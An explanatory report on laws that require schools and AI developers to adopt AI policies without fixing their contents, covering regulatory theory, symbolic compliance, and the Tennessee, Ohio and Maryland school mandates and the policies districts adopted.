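# Legal mandates that require an AI safety policy without specifying its contents

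## What it means to require a policy without saying what it must contain

A law can require an organisation to have a policy on artificial intelligence (AI) but let the organisation decide its contents. For example, the Tennessee General Assembly's *Tennessee SB 1711 (Use of AI Technology by Students)* requires each local school board to adopt "a policy regarding the use of artificial intelligence" by students, teachers and staff. Each board decides whether a pupil may draft an essay with a chatbot. The law took effect on 11 March 2024, according to the Tennessee Department of Education's *2024 Legislative Report* (2024).

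Similar requirements apply well beyond schools. California, New York and the European Union require the companies that train the most capable AI models, known as frontier developers, to write safety frameworks that explain how they assess and limit severe risks from those models. Other laws make companies disclose their policies on forced labour, ethics or cybersecurity. Some of these requirements predate AI regulation. Massachusetts has required factories to plan how to reduce their use of toxic chemicals since 1989, and American schools have long had to write policies on food and bullying. The dispute over all these laws is whether they produce working safeguards or only documents.

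### From a bare requirement to a required result

A content-free mandate is a law that requires a policy to exist but sets none of its contents. Few laws fit this definition completely. Most fall somewhere on a scale of how much content they specify, which an invented law on public swimming pools can illustrate.

| What the law demands | Invented rule for swimming pools |
|---|---|
| A policy must exist (content-free mandate) | Every pool must have a written safety policy. |
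| The policy must cover certain subjects (topic list) | The policy must address supervision, water quality and emergencies. |
| The policy must include particular measures (minimum content) | The policy must provide one lifeguard for every 40 swimmers. |
| The organisation must achieve a result | Bacteria in the water must stay below a fixed level. |

A pool could meet the bare requirement with a policy that only asks swimmers to take care. Under the topic list, the policy would have to mention supervision, but "the manager will decide how many lifeguards to employ" would be enough. Only the minimum-content rule excludes a policy that provides no lifeguards. The rule about bacteria doesn't require a policy.

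Even Tennessee's law specifies some content, since it names the people and purposes a policy must cover. Ohio's requirement for school districts specifies almost nothing. Maryland, Virginia, Idaho, Oklahoma and Florida specify more, to differing degrees, because they tie school AI policies to state rules. The federal requirement for school wellness policies is mostly a list of topics with a few minimum standards, while state anti-bullying laws range from nearly bare to quite detailed.

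California's SB 53 sets the topics that an AI developer's safety policy must cover. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), large developers must publish and follow a framework covering how they test for dangerous capabilities and what precautions they will take. New York's RAISE Act will require much the same from 1 January 2027. The EU comes closer to setting minimum content. Developers can show compliance with its AI Act by signing a code of practice, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that signatories' frameworks must meet specified risk management criteria.

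Among the disclosure rules, the United Kingdom's law on modern slavery statements suggests topics for companies to cover, while Australia's makes the topics compulsory. US securities rules mostly require companies to report whether they have a given code or process, and to describe it. State pollution-planning laws prescribe the analysis a factory must do but let the factory choose its measures. US discrimination law differs from all of these because its statutes ban discrimination but do not generally require a written policy. Employers wrote policies anyway, partly to protect themselves in court.

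The scale leaves out whether the organisation must follow its own policy. A policy can be binding or optional regardless of how detailed it is.

### Regulation through management

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, classify regulation by the stage of an organisation's work at which government intervenes. Technology-based regulation prescribes equipment or methods. Performance-based regulation sets a result and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. Management-based regulation intervenes earlier, at the planning stage, by requiring the firm to study a risk and write its own rules for controlling it. A mandate that requires a policy without specifying its contents is the most minimal form of management-based regulation. Coglianese and Lazer also count disclosure rules as an elementary form, if they aim to change what managers do and not just to inform the public.

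Their fullest example is food safety. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture issued rules requiring meat and poultry plants to review each stage of production, identify the points where they could control contamination, set a limit for each point, monitor it, keep records and correct any lapse. The plants choose the limits and the methods. Older methods had failed because inspectors could not see or smell microbes on carcasses, and laboratory results sometimes arrived after perishable meat had shipped.

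Coglianese and Lazer derive their conditions from cases like this. If government can measure the result cheaply, it can regulate performance. If firms resemble one another and their technology is stable, it can prescribe the technology. The case for management-based regulation is strongest when firms differ or change quickly and the harm is difficult or expensive to measure. Firms then know far more than the regulator about where things could go wrong, so it makes sense to use that knowledge.

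Knowledge is not motivation, though, and here they offer a simple model. Planning costs a firm C. Carrying out the plan brings the firm a net payoff M, which it learns only by planning, so beforehand it has only an expected payoff, E(M). Left alone, the firm plans if E(M) is greater than C, and carries out the plan if M turns out to be positive. This gives four cases:

- If E(M) exceeds C and M is positive, the firm needs no mandate.
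- If E(M) is less than C but M is positive, a duty to plan is enough. The firm would not have looked for improvements, but having found them it has its own reasons to adopt them. The Massachusetts toxics law rests on this theory.
- If E(M) exceeds C but M is negative, the firm plans willingly and then shelves the plan, so the regulator must enforce its execution.
- If E(M) is less than C and M is negative, the regulator must enforce both. Coglianese and Lazer think this is probably the most common case.

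Requiring a firm to carry out its plans can discourage it from planning. Suppose planning has a 10% chance of revealing a change worth $1 million to the firm. The expected benefit is $100,000, so the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. Now add a 10% chance that planning reveals a measure that benefits only the public, on which the regulator would force the firm to spend $2 million. The expected benefit to the firm falls to minus $100,000, and it is better off not planning. If the law requires it to plan anyway, it has a reason to hide what it finds.

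When a law requires an organisation to follow a policy it writes itself, each specific promise in the policy is something the organisation could be found to have violated, so the easiest way to comply is to promise little. A duty to follow the policy therefore does not make up for the lack of required contents, and may even lead the organisation to put less in the policy.

Coglianese and Lazer argue that inspectors struggle to enforce vague criteria without being arbitrary, while detailed criteria take away the flexibility that justified the approach. The Massachusetts law, for example, requires a "comprehensive economic and technical evaluation" of ways to reduce toxics use, whereas federal rules on chemical accidents list eight matters that a plant's operating procedures must address, from initial startup to equipment inspections. A common compromise is to keep the binding rule general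 and put the detail in optional guidance. A model policy, a template that a state agency or association offers for schools to adopt as their own, works in a similar way. The risk in both cases is that everyone comes to treat the optional text as the rule.

### Why lawmakers leave the contents open

The usual reason for leaving the contents of an AI policy open is that the technology varies too much and changes too fast for fixed rules. Coglianese and Crum (2025) make this case in *Leashes, not guardrails*. A ban on using race as a variable, for instance, would not stop a model from learning to discriminate through postal codes, and might stop developers from finding the problem. They accept that narrow products can still face ordinary tests, so an AI-assisted brake should stop the car like any other brake. For general-purpose models they recommend management-based regulation. They compare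 it to a leash, which protects others only while a person keeps a firm grip on it. Their argument therefore supports supervised risk management, which requires much more than having a written policy.

School laws have a different rationale, which is local control. Joey Hensley, the Tennessee senator behind SB 1711, said the bill lets districts choose whether and how to use AI for learning (*Tennessee Bill on AI in Schools*, 2024). Klein (2024) had noted the same feature in *These State Lawmakers Want All School Districts to Craft AI Policies* when the bill first appeared. California's legislators instead wanted uniform reporting. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026) reproduces their finding that major developers already published frameworks voluntarily but that not all reported consistently or sufficiently.

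Sometimes a law is open-ended because that is what the parties could agree on. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, trace the Massachusetts law to a cluster of childhood leukaemia cases in the town of Woburn. By the late 1980s an environmental group, MassPIRG, looked likely to win a ban or phase-out of many toxic chemicals. Industry negotiated to prevent this, and the legislature unanimously passed an act that required firms to write plans but not to carry them out. Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen (2024), in *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?*, question researchers' usual assumption that empty policies are a failure of the lawmaker's intention. The Massachusetts bargain gives some reason to question it, since at least one party wanted a weaker law.

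The persistent worry about all such laws is that firms will, in Coglianese and Lazer's phrase, "simply go through the motions". They add that the conditions that prevent government from prescribing a technology or measuring a result also tend to prevent it from recognising good management. Regulators are therefore most likely to choose this approach where it is hardest to check whether firms are managing well.

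### Symbolic compliance and decoupling

Symbolic compliance means adopting the visible forms of compliance, such as a written policy, with little change in conduct. The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed the idea in her studies of how US employers responded to discrimination law. Decoupling is a broader term for a gap between policy and conduct, whatever the cause, and it does not imply bad faith.

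*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) is the classic account of why organisations have so many formal rules with so little connection to daily work. It argues that the rules bring legitimacy. A firm with a safety department and No Smoking signs is harder to accuse of negligence, whether or not anyone enforces the signs. But general rules fit varied work badly, and strict enforcement would record every case where they don't fit. So organisations keep the rules separate from the work by delegating to professionals, leaving goals vague and avoiding inspection. Schools, in Meyer and Rowan's phrase, "produce students, not learning", and play down measures of achievement. Boards, accrediting agencies and governments accept the credentials at face value because this is more stable than inspection and control.

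Meyer and Rowan did not regard this as fraud. People who believe in an organisation's formal commitments may work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well. Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether such organisations do better or worse overall. Westphal and Zajac's *Explaining Institutional Decoupling* describes a case that looks deliberate. It follows large US corporations that adopted share buyback programmes in the late 1980s and early 1990s, under outside pressure to show control over managers. Some bought back their shares, but in others the programme remained largely symbolic.

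In each of these examples the gap lies between policy and practice. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that a gap between practice and result has become more common and more consequential. In these cases the organisation carries out its policy, but the policy does little for the goal behind it. They expect the organisation to end up with a more complicated internal structure, endless reform, and resources diverted from its core goals. Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong (2022), in *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations*, reviewed 60 articles on decoupling and linked this growth to the spread of auditing. Closer monitoring pushes organisations to implement policies that they once adopted for show, but they can still miss the goal.

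When a law requires a policy without specifying its contents, the policy may commit nobody to anything, which is a further difficulty that comes before either gap. For example, if a school board's entire AI policy read "teachers will use their judgement", the board could follow it perfectly without being committed to any particular practice.

### Four links from law to outcome

A mandate that doesn't specify what a policy must contain reduces harm only if the law leads an organisation to write a policy, the policy contains specific commitments, the organisation puts them into practice, and doing so improves the outcome. Any of these steps can fail even if the others succeed, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

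The basic evidence that a mandate leads organisations to write policies is a count of how many have one by the deadline. This count can overstate the law's effect, since some organisations would have written a policy anyway, as the leading AI developers did. A better measure compares the same organisations before and after the law, or compares them with similar organisations the law does not cover.

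Finding out whether a policy contains specific commitments requires reading it. A commitment is specific if an outsider could in principle catch the organisation breaking it, usually because it names an action, a threshold, a date or a person responsible. Researchers can score policies on these features, but a score describes only one version, and organisations revise their policies. *Silent Revision* (2026) assembled every public version of twelve AI developers' safety frameworks and examined what share of the material changes to commitments a reader could identify from the developer's own account of each revision. It found that the share was low and that the omissions were not random.

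Checking commitments against practice takes evidence from outside the document, and preferably from outside the organisation: inspections, internal records, interviews with staff and whistleblowers. This evidence is expensive to get. Coglianese and Lazer report that the US Food and Drug Administration could inspect fish processors only once a year, and that in about half the visits the product line under inspection was not running, so inspectors reviewed paperwork. The Department of Agriculture kept staff in every meat plant, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44. In 42 of those, the plant's hazard analysis was incomplete, so the plant could follow its plan faithfully and still miss hazards the plan left out.

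To show that a change in practice reduced harm, the evidence has to include a measure of the harm and an estimate of what would have happened without the law. Salmonella in US meat and poultry fell by roughly 10 to 60%, depending on the product, after the planning rules came in. That is encouraging, given the state of the plans. But this is a before-and-after comparison, and the department imposed limits on Salmonella at the same time, so the drop can't all be credited to planning. A stronger design compares places with and without the law, as the economist Lori Bennear did for pollution planning. Even that may not work for very rare harms. Coglianese and Lazer point out that serious chemical accidents were already unlikely before regulation, so a decade without one is little evidence that the rules worked. The same is true of the catastrophic risks that AI safety frameworks address, so the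 evidence there will have to come mostly from the commitments themselves and from whether developers keep them.

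## Tennessee and Ohio: every school district must adopt an AI policy

Tennessee and Ohio come closest to requiring an AI policy without specifying its contents. They differ mainly in what happens after a district adopts one. Tennessee's school boards must send the policy to the state every year and explain how they will enforce it. The section of Ohio law that created the mandate requires nothing further after adoption.

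### A deadline and a yearly report in Tennessee

Tennessee's mandate, Public Chapter 550 of 2024, applies only to the use of AI "for instructional and assignment purposes", so it probably doesn't cover a district's use of AI to plan bus routes or screen job applicants. School boards had to put a policy into effect by the 2024–25 school year. They also had to report to the state education department by 1 July 2024, less than four months after the law took effect, and must do so every 1 July. Each report must include the policy and describe how the board will enforce it in the coming year. The governing bodies of charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run, have the same duties.

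The most demanding part of the law is the requirement that each board tell the state every year how it will enforce its policy, although the policy itself can be vague. The act does not let the department reject a weak policy or plan, and it sets no penalty for a board that submits nothing. Public university governing boards, by contrast, had until 1 July 2025 to adopt a policy, post it online and send it to two legislative committee chairs. Any that failed to do so had to appear before a joint committee within 60 days to explain why.

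Some districts were still writing their policies when the first reports to the state were due on 1 July 2024. Tennessee Firefly's *AI policies are still a work in progress* reported in June that Johnson City planned to unveil its guidelines in August, and that a Rutherford County committee of teachers, principals, community members and board members would not meet to establish a policy until July. Nashville's board approved its guidelines in the last full week of July, according to Tennessee Firefly's *Metro Nashville Public Schools approves new AI policy guidelines* (2024). The three districts probably could not have sent the state an adopted policy by the deadline, but all were writing one for the new school year, and the law seems to have set that timetable.

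### How a template spread

A school board with a few months to write rules for an unfamiliar technology has good reason to use a template. One template, *Use of Artificial Intelligence Programs* (2024), has a version date of 18 June, 13 days before the first reports were due. Its heading still reads "Click here to choose a school board". Its legal references link to the Tennessee School Boards Association's website, so it almost certainly came from the association.

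A year later, University Schools, a group of schools tied to the University of Memphis, issued *Use of Artificial Intelligence Programs* (2025), which has the same title and code number (4.214) as the template and nearly the same text. It also keeps the template's mistakes. The items in one list repeat the word "would" from the sentence that introduces them, and a stray semicolon appears before a full stop.

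The shared text does contain some specific commitments:

- Students and teachers may use only approved AI programs for instruction and student work.
- Employees may not put personal, financial or other confidential information into an AI system.
- Staff must check AI outputs against reliable sources, and must disclose their use of AI where hiding it would mislead a supervisor.

If a teacher broke the second rule by pasting a student's records into a chatbot, an outsider could catch it. But teachers "may allow" students to use approved programs, and the text gives no guidance on when they should, which is the main question for classrooms. It also sets no penalties and no procedure for handling suspected misuse. The only enforcement requirement is a report that the director of schools writes each June and sends to the state after the board approves it.

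University Schools made few substantive changes to the template, and most of them removed material. The template lists five subjects that students must learn about, including how to judge whether an AI answer is accurate and when getting help becomes cheating. University Schools replaced the list with a sentence that requires instruction on responsible use and tells students to follow the school's academic integrity standards. It also dropped the commitment to give parents a list of approved programs on the district website. Its only substantive addition was a ban on outputs that would violate University of Memphis rules on AI. The cuts fit Coglianese and Lazer's worry that organisations will promise little when they have to keep their promises. Another possible explanation is that the school already had integrity rules covering the same subjects.

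The shortest Tennessee text is the draft *Artificial Intelligence* policy of the Tennessee Public Charter School Commission, which authorises some of the state's charter schools. It has two paragraphs. One requires each charter school's governing body to adopt an AI policy, and the other repeats the yearly reporting duty. The draft sets no classroom rules, perhaps because the commission oversees schools and does not teach in them.

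### What district leaders reported a year later

The best evidence on Tennessee districts since the law is a spring 2025 survey that SCORE, an education nonprofit in the state, ran with the superintendents' organisation and the State Board of Education. Glover (2025), in *Survey Findings Capture AI Use in Tennessee School Districts*, reports 86 responses from the 147 districts asked, about three-quarters from superintendents or directors of schools. Of the respondents, 85% said their educators were using AI, and almost a quarter said educators used it often. Nearly two-thirds of the districts had provided AI training in the past school year.

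Respondents' knowledge of their own district's AI policy varied, although by then every district should have had one for most of a school year. Many of them held the post that the template makes responsible for reporting on enforcement. Half of all respondents thought their local policy should give more attention to support and training, and about 40% wanted more on data privacy and security. When asked what they needed to succeed with AI, 85% chose more professional development and 82% chose guidance on best practice.

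Glover writes that some districts were responding to teachers who were already using AI, while in others the 2024 law prompted a more systematic approach. This suggests the mandate had some effect beyond paperwork, but the survey can't show how much. It has no figures from before the law, it relies on the leaders' own accounts, and the 61 districts that did not reply may well have been the ones paying least attention.

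A district's first AI policy can leave much unsettled. In June 2026, two years after the first reports were due, Knox County's leaders were still working out how students and staff should use AI, according to WIVK's *Knox County Schools Exploring Responsible AI Use for Students and Staff* (2026). By August the district was considering new restrictions, according to WIVK's *Knox County Schools Considers Social Media Ban for Elementary Students* (2026). This is probably partly a healthy revision in response to a changing technology and partly a sign that the original mandate had not made the district settle the difficult questions.

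### Ohio's shorter requirement

Ohio's legislature put its mandate in House Bill 96, the 2025 state budget. Under section 3301.24 of the Ohio Revised Code, *Artificial intelligence policy* (2025), each school district, community school (Ohio's term for a charter school) and science and technology school "shall adopt a policy on the use of artificial intelligence" by 1 July 2026. A district or school "may adopt the department's model policy".

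The section has only those two sentences on local policies. A one-line policy would comply whether it banned AI or allowed every use of it. The statute is more specific about the optional model policy than about the compulsory local one. It required the state education department to write a model that addressed appropriate use by students and staff for educational purposes.

The legislature was willing to dictate the contents of school policy elsewhere in the same budget, which required districts to adopt a policy banning mobile phones during the school day by 1 January 2026, according to Axios' *Ohio schools must set AI policies by mid-2026* (2025). On AI, legislators wanted districts to have a position but did not choose one for them. State Senator Andrew Brenner, who chairs the Senate Education Committee, told the Dayton Daily News that he and many colleagues felt it was time for schools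 to decide how they would use AI in the classroom.

Tennessee's deadline came two years before Ohio's, but accounts of the Ohio law often say that Ohio was the first state to require school AI policies. The error appears in WHIO's *Ohio becomes first state to require AI policies in public schools* (2026), Tech & Learning's *Ohio Is The First State To Mandate School Districts Have A Formal AI Policy* and the law firm KJK's *Ohio's July 1, 2026 School AI Policy Deadline* (2026).

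The other error is the claim that a district writing its own policy must align it with the state's model policy. It appears in AI for Education's *Ohio Mandates AI Policy in K-12* and Quackenbush's *Ohio first state to require AI guidelines in all public schools*. The statute contains no such condition. When the Ohio Department of Education and Workforce (2025) released the model on 30 December, it described it as a template that districts could "adopt as written or customize to meet local needs". A board that believes it has to match the model has little reason to think through rules of its own.

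### Ohio's model policy, part by part

The Ohio Department of Education and Workforce's model policy, *AI in Education*, is the closest thing Ohio has to a statewide standard, because a district can comply by adopting it word for word. It opens with a statement of purpose and some definitions, followed by eight substantive sections.

| Part of the model | What it commits a district to | What it leaves to judgement |
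|---|---|---|
| AI literacy | Build AI literacy for all students and educators, including through the curriculum | What AI literacy is, and what each age group should learn |
| Consultation | Convene an AI workgroup or widen an existing one; add AI updates to existing communication with families | How often the group meets, and what happens to its advice |
| Data privacy | Follow privacy law and existing policies; vet AI systems for encryption, access control and responsible data use | Which standards are "rigorous" enough, and who does the vetting |
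| Buying AI tools | Assess privacy, accessibility, cost and fit with the district's goals | How to weigh these, and which tools to approve |
| Ethical use | Keep people "at the core of every AI-related decision" | Which decisions need a person's approval |
| Acceptable use | Forbid unapproved tools and AI-assisted bullying; set no assignment that needs a tool the district cannot provide | When students may use AI, which depends on the teacher and the assignment |
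| Academic integrity | Forbid AI-generated work in place of a student's own; require citation of AI assistance | How to investigate suspected misuse, and what penalty follows |
| Review | Monitor the technology and update the policy | How often, and by what measure of success |

Some of these commitments are specific enough that a parent could show a violation, for example if a teacher set homework requiring a paid chatbot the district did not supply. The ban on unapproved tools is also clear, though how much it restricts depends on which tools the district approves.

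Much of the rest is advice, or an instruction to write further rules. Under the model, a district "should specify procedures" for investigating misuse, but a board that adopts this sentence unchanged still has no procedures. The legislature leaves the most important choice, when students may use AI, to the board, which leaves it to each teacher. This is sensible because the right answer for a spelling test differs from the right answer for a research project. But a student in a district with a fully compliant policy may still have to ask in every class whether AI is allowed.

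The state's advisers had recommended something firmer. The department's page *AI Model Policy for Ohio Districts and Schools* lists what a coalition of educators, businesses, nonprofits and officials thought a local policy should include, starting with "clearly defined uses of AI by students and staff". According to KJK, the department did produce a graded scale of student AI use, but put it in a separate teaching resource, so districts don't adopt the scale when they adopt the model policy.

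The model policy doesn't mention AI detectors, programs that estimate whether a machine wrote a text. KJK considers this a serious gap because schools may punish students based on a detector's score. It cites a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues in which detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of English-test essays by non-native writers. Chris Serio, an English teacher in Cleveland, told Signal Cleveland about a similar problem with an AI feedback tool in the district's English curriculum, which regularly flags student writing as plagiarism even when he helped the student write it. His district's AI policy is closely based on the state's, which would not help a student challenge such a result.

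Special education is almost entirely missing from the model too. It suggests including special education staff in the workgroup, and a closing note suggests that districts may want to update related policies. KJK points to *William A. v. Clarksville-Montgomery County School System* (2025), in which a federal appeals court considered a dyslexic student in Tennessee who had graduated with a 3.4 grade average but could not read properly. He would dictate a topic, have a program such as ChatGPT generate the paper, and run the result through Grammarly. The court agreed that the school system had denied him the appropriate education that federal law guarantees, because the accommodations did the work for him. AI was only one of several accommodations in the case, but the ruling binds federal courts in Ohio and Tennessee.

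The model policy's ban on AI-generated work in place of student work doesn't cover this, because it deals with students misrepresenting their work, and in the Tennessee case the software was part of the help the student received. A district needs a different kind of rule to decide when assistive software is helping a student learn to read and when it is hiding that the student can't. KJK sells advice on AI policies, so it has an interest in finding gaps, but this one is plain from the text.

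### Copying the model and adding to it

Cleveland's board unanimously passed its policy on 23 June 2026, eight days before the deadline. Signal Cleveland found that entire sections matched the state's language. Victor Lee, a Stanford researcher who studies AI in schools, told the outlet that the state's text covers key issues such as ethics, privacy and procurement, but he wanted it to be more specific about what "AI literacy" means. After the policy had passed, Amara Owens, a student about to enter 10th grade, wanted to know whether the district would bring AI into classrooms or only let teachers use it if they wished.

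A copied policy can still have practical effects. Cleveland requires its IT department to approve AI tools, and the district blocks unapproved ones on its wireless network. The block is a working safeguard, though it does not cover a student's phone on a mobile connection or a laptop at home. The available reporting does not establish whether the block came before the policy.

Other boards got the state's wording through a vendor. Neola, a company that supplies policy text to school boards, combined most of the model with material of its own. The version in force in Perry, *Artificial Intelligence ("AI")* (2025), which the board revised in April 2026, follows the model so closely that it keeps the state's advice to districts. It says that "districts and schools may want to consider" a model policy on non-consensual intimate images, so the board's own policy suggests that the board consider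 adopting one.

Neola's version is firmer than the state's in some places. The superintendent "shall" specify procedures for investigating misuse, where the state model has "should". It also directly bans using AI to make false and derogatory depictions of students, staff or board members. But Perry's policy lacks the state's rule against assignments that require tools the district can't provide, which is one of the few commitments in the model that a parent could easily check.

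The Niles board started from the same Neola text and added to it. Its *Artificial Intelligence ("AI")* (2024), revised in March 2026, names a technology supervisor to oversee compliance and allows only proprietary tools that a committee has approved. Staff need a supervisor's permission before entering sensitive information into an AI system. A section on disability covers text-to-speech and captioning, and leaves more specialised uses to each student's individual education plan. Violations can lead to expulsion or dismissal.

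More detail is not always better. The Niles policy favors proprietary systems partly on the ground that their data sources can be verified as accurate. That is not a safe assumption about commercial chatbots, which also learn from huge amounts of unchecked text. A teacher who believed it might check a chatbot's answers less carefully.

These policies also allow a rough before-and-after comparison. The Niles board first adopted an AI policy in November 2024, months before Ohio's mandate existed. A Neola template called *Artificial Intelligence ("AI")* (2024), issued that September, was much less detailed. It authorised the superintendent to support AI when consistent with the district's "mission, goals, and operational integrity", and the Niles policy still contains that sentence. Perry also had a policy before the mandate, as did a third Ohio board, whose *Artificial Intelligence ("AI")*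 (2024) dates from December 2024 and opens with the same Neola paragraphs.

All three boards revised their policies in March or April 2026, after the state had published its model. The mandate probably led these districts to expand their existing policies rather than adopt their first ones. A count of districts with a policy would not show this effect.

### Columbus writes its own policy

Columbus City Schools, the state's largest district, with about 46,000 students, took longer. Its board adopted a policy on 31 March 2026. It had been considering one for almost a year, according to WOSU's *Columbus City Schools to consider new AI policy giving teachers discretion* (2026). Christopher Lockhart, the district's chief information officer, led a working group of teachers, administrators and IT staff. He told Tech & Learning that he wanted the loudest objectors in the room during the drafting,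 so they could say what they disliked and ask for changes.

The Columbus policy lets teachers decide whether students may use AI on each assignment, for example to brainstorm or to review a finished draft. The state model leaves the consequences of misuse to the district. Columbus treats unauthorised use as plagiarism, unauthorised collaboration or misrepresentation, and the school may discipline the student under its code of conduct. The policy also restricts which platforms people may use and aims to keep student and staff data from being used to train AI models.

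Even this policy borrows some of its text. Its statement that AI is not a substitute for student effort comes from the state model. Lockhart told WOSU that the section on fake images did too, but the state model contains no ban on fake images. The passage WOSU describes matches Neola's wording almost exactly, and the policy has the same number Neola uses, 7540.09. Columbus differs from a district that copies the model more in how long people argued over the policy and what the district wrote to accompany it than in the policy's wording.

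The board sets general policy, and the superintendent fills in most of the detail through administrative guidelines. Lockhart advises against naming products such as ChatGPT or Claude in a board policy, because the products keep changing and every amendment has to go back to the board. Axios reported that he made a similar point to a board committee in June 2025, arguing for flexibility to avoid "handcuffing ourselves".

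In Columbus the second layer is quite specific. The district uses Microsoft Copilot as its main AI service and has no contract for ChatGPT. Hoodline's *Columbus Classrooms Put AI On A Short Leash* (2026), an AI-assisted news article, describes guidance that varies by age. Children up to fifth grade use AI only in closely supervised, teacher-led activities. Students in grades six to eight use it in class with guidance, and high school students may use it for research, writing and planning under certain conditions.

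A researcher who scored only the board's policy would therefore underrate Columbus. The same is true of Mad River, a district near Dayton, where the superintendent told WHIO that a separate playbook sets out appropriate and inappropriate uses and lists approved tools. This arrangement weakens accountability. Ohio boards must adopt and amend policies in open session, but Lockhart's guidelines, which contain the rules students meet in class, can change without a board vote.

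### Whether the mandates made boards decide

The main argument for such a bare mandate is that it forces districts to decide. Lockhart told Tech & Learning that the state had offered schools good resources on AI for years but had never pushed them to act. Districts could now choose whether to use AI, he said, "but you have to do something". He thought some had preferred to ignore the issue. On this view, the policy's contents matter less than the discussion the law forces a school board to have, and a legislature that dictated the contents would cut that discussion short.

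There is decent evidence that many districts had been putting off adopting an AI policy. Before Ohio issued its model policy, the Dayton Daily News reviewed school board policies in its area and found that many districts had nothing on AI. Dayton Public Schools had recently authorised the purchase of AI tools for a new school without having a policy on their use. The Ohio School Boards Association already offered its members a free, prewritten AI policy, but an official there saw no real trend towards or against adopting one, so the template had not been enough to make most boards act.

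The deadline seems to have prompted some districts to act. Beaver Local, a district in eastern Ohio, discussed the new requirement at its June 2026 meeting, according to the Morning Journal's *Beaver Local school board discusses requirements on AI, cybersecurity* (2026), and Cleveland voted the same month. The case that the mandate prompted action is weaker for the districts that did best, since Columbus already had its working group and Mad River had spent about three years on its policy. The law probably made the most difference to boards that had done the least, which also have the most reason to adopt the model policy as written. A board that does so complies without deciding when students may use AI or what happens if they misuse it.

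Nobody appears to have published a count of how many Ohio districts met the deadline, or a study of what their policies contain. Such a count is difficult because section 3301.24 does not require districts to submit their policies anywhere. It also sets no penalty for missing the deadline. The Dayton Daily News reported that the legislature had told the department to collect data on how schools use AI. That data could eventually help, but it would not show whether anyone follows the policies. *How are central Ohio school districts implementing the state's AI policy requirement?* (Haq, 2026) found that, almost three months after the deadline, each district was implementing the requirement in its own way.

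No study in either state seems to have examined whether the policies changed what happens in classrooms, such as how often students hand in AI-written work or how often staff put student records into a chatbot. Tennessee is the better place for such a study. If boards have complied, its education department now has three years of policies and enforcement plans, so researchers could compare what each board promised in 2024 with what it promises today.

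## Maryland, Virginia, Idaho, Oklahoma and Florida: school AI policies tied to state rules

In 2026, Idaho, Maryland, Oklahoma and Virginia adopted laws that require the state education department to write guidance on AI and require school boards to adopt policies that align with it, according to the education news outlet K-12 Dive. These laws are stricter than Ohio's, which lets a school board ignore the state's model policy and adopt a one-sentence policy of its own. Florida's State Board of Education went further than these four states that September, with a rule that lists 15 requirements for every district's policy.

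### What "align" requires

When local AI policies must align with state guidance, the education department can set minimum content for them without going back to the legislature. How much it sets depends on how firm the guidance is. If the guidance forbids staff to enter student names into a chatbot, a local policy that allows it doesn't align, but if the guidance only asks districts to consider privacy, almost any policy that mentions privacy will comply.

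None of the four provisions that create the duty requires a district to submit its policy for approval or sets a penalty for a policy that falls short, so the board that wrote the policy initially decides whether it aligns with state rules. Bills in two other states address this problem. FutureEd's *Legislative Tracker* (2026) describes a West Virginia bill that would automatically apply the state's model policy to any district without a compliant policy by July 2027. A South Carolina bill would let parents seek a court order or damages.

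### Maryland's 120 days

The Maryland General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Ready Schools Act* (2026), or SB 720, requires each local school system to have a policy aligned with state guidance within 120 days of the guidance's release. The governor approved the act on 26 May, according to LegiScan's *MD SB720* (2026). The education department had already shown draft guidance to the State Board of Education in February. Richard Kincaid, an assistant state superintendent, told the broadcaster WBOC that districts had until 22 October.

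The guidance has eight elements, including data privacy, bias and "human-centered" teaching, according to Maryland Matters' *Maryland school districts face fall deadline to set AI policies*. Districts must apply the department's criteria before approving an AI tool and keep reviewing the tool after approval. They should also clearly define appropriate use in class. Kincaid told WBOC that privacy, data security and human oversight were nonnegotiable but that districts could choose their own tools. The guidance therefore comes close to setting minimum content for how districts approve tools. On classroom use, it is closer to a list of topics, because districts must define appropriate use but can choose almost any definition.

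Each school system must also name a coordinator, a central-office employee who deals with the state on AI. This makes an identifiable person responsible for the policy, which Ohio's law does not do. The requirement also adds staffing costs. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026) reports that Anne Arundel, Frederick and St. Mary's counties expected to hire AI specialists. The state education department had too little expertise and needed three new staff.

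The department's limited capacity also affected how Maryland vets AI tools. An earlier version of the bill would have had a university help the state evaluate tools and certify that they met state guidelines. The Maryland State Department of Education objected that evaluating so many changing products would greatly expand its work and might expose it to liability. It proposed that districts evaluate tools themselves using a rubric, a standard set of criteria. The final act requires every school system to use the rubric when selecting tools but does not forbid choosing a tool that scores badly. A separate clause requires school systems to follow the state's AI procurement rules, which had not previously applied to them.

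### What Maryland districts did by the autumn

Many school systems already had policies consistent with the guidance, according to *Deadline for AI Policies in Local Schools Approaches in Maryland* (2026), a post on the state county association's blog, Conduit Street. Worcester County had started about two years earlier, so the act probably changed little there. The county uses MagicSchool, a platform that lets teachers read what students type and control when they can use AI.

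Wicomico County was still drafting its AI policy in July. The draft required students to cite AI like any other source, but left the hardest question, how to distinguish legitimate help from cheating, to a committee. A board could adopt that text on time before the committee had answered that question.

Frederick County's school board voted 6–1 on 7 October to ban students in every grade from using AI (Rajaee, *Frederick County School Board votes to ban AI use*, 2026). The ban has exceptions for lessons about AI and for students with disabilities (TechSpot, *School district makes dramatic U-turn on AI*, 2026). Weeks earlier, the district had begun letting older students use Google's Gemini with a teacher's permission. Its curriculum director said Gemini was the only tool the district had evaluated that met the state's safety and privacy standards. Board members objected that parents had received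 no warning, and there was concern that teachers could not switch Gemini off on student devices.

Worcester teaches students to use AI in their work and Frederick forbids them to use it, yet both policies could plausibly fit the same guidance. Frederick's ban defines appropriate use more clearly than Wicomico's draft did.

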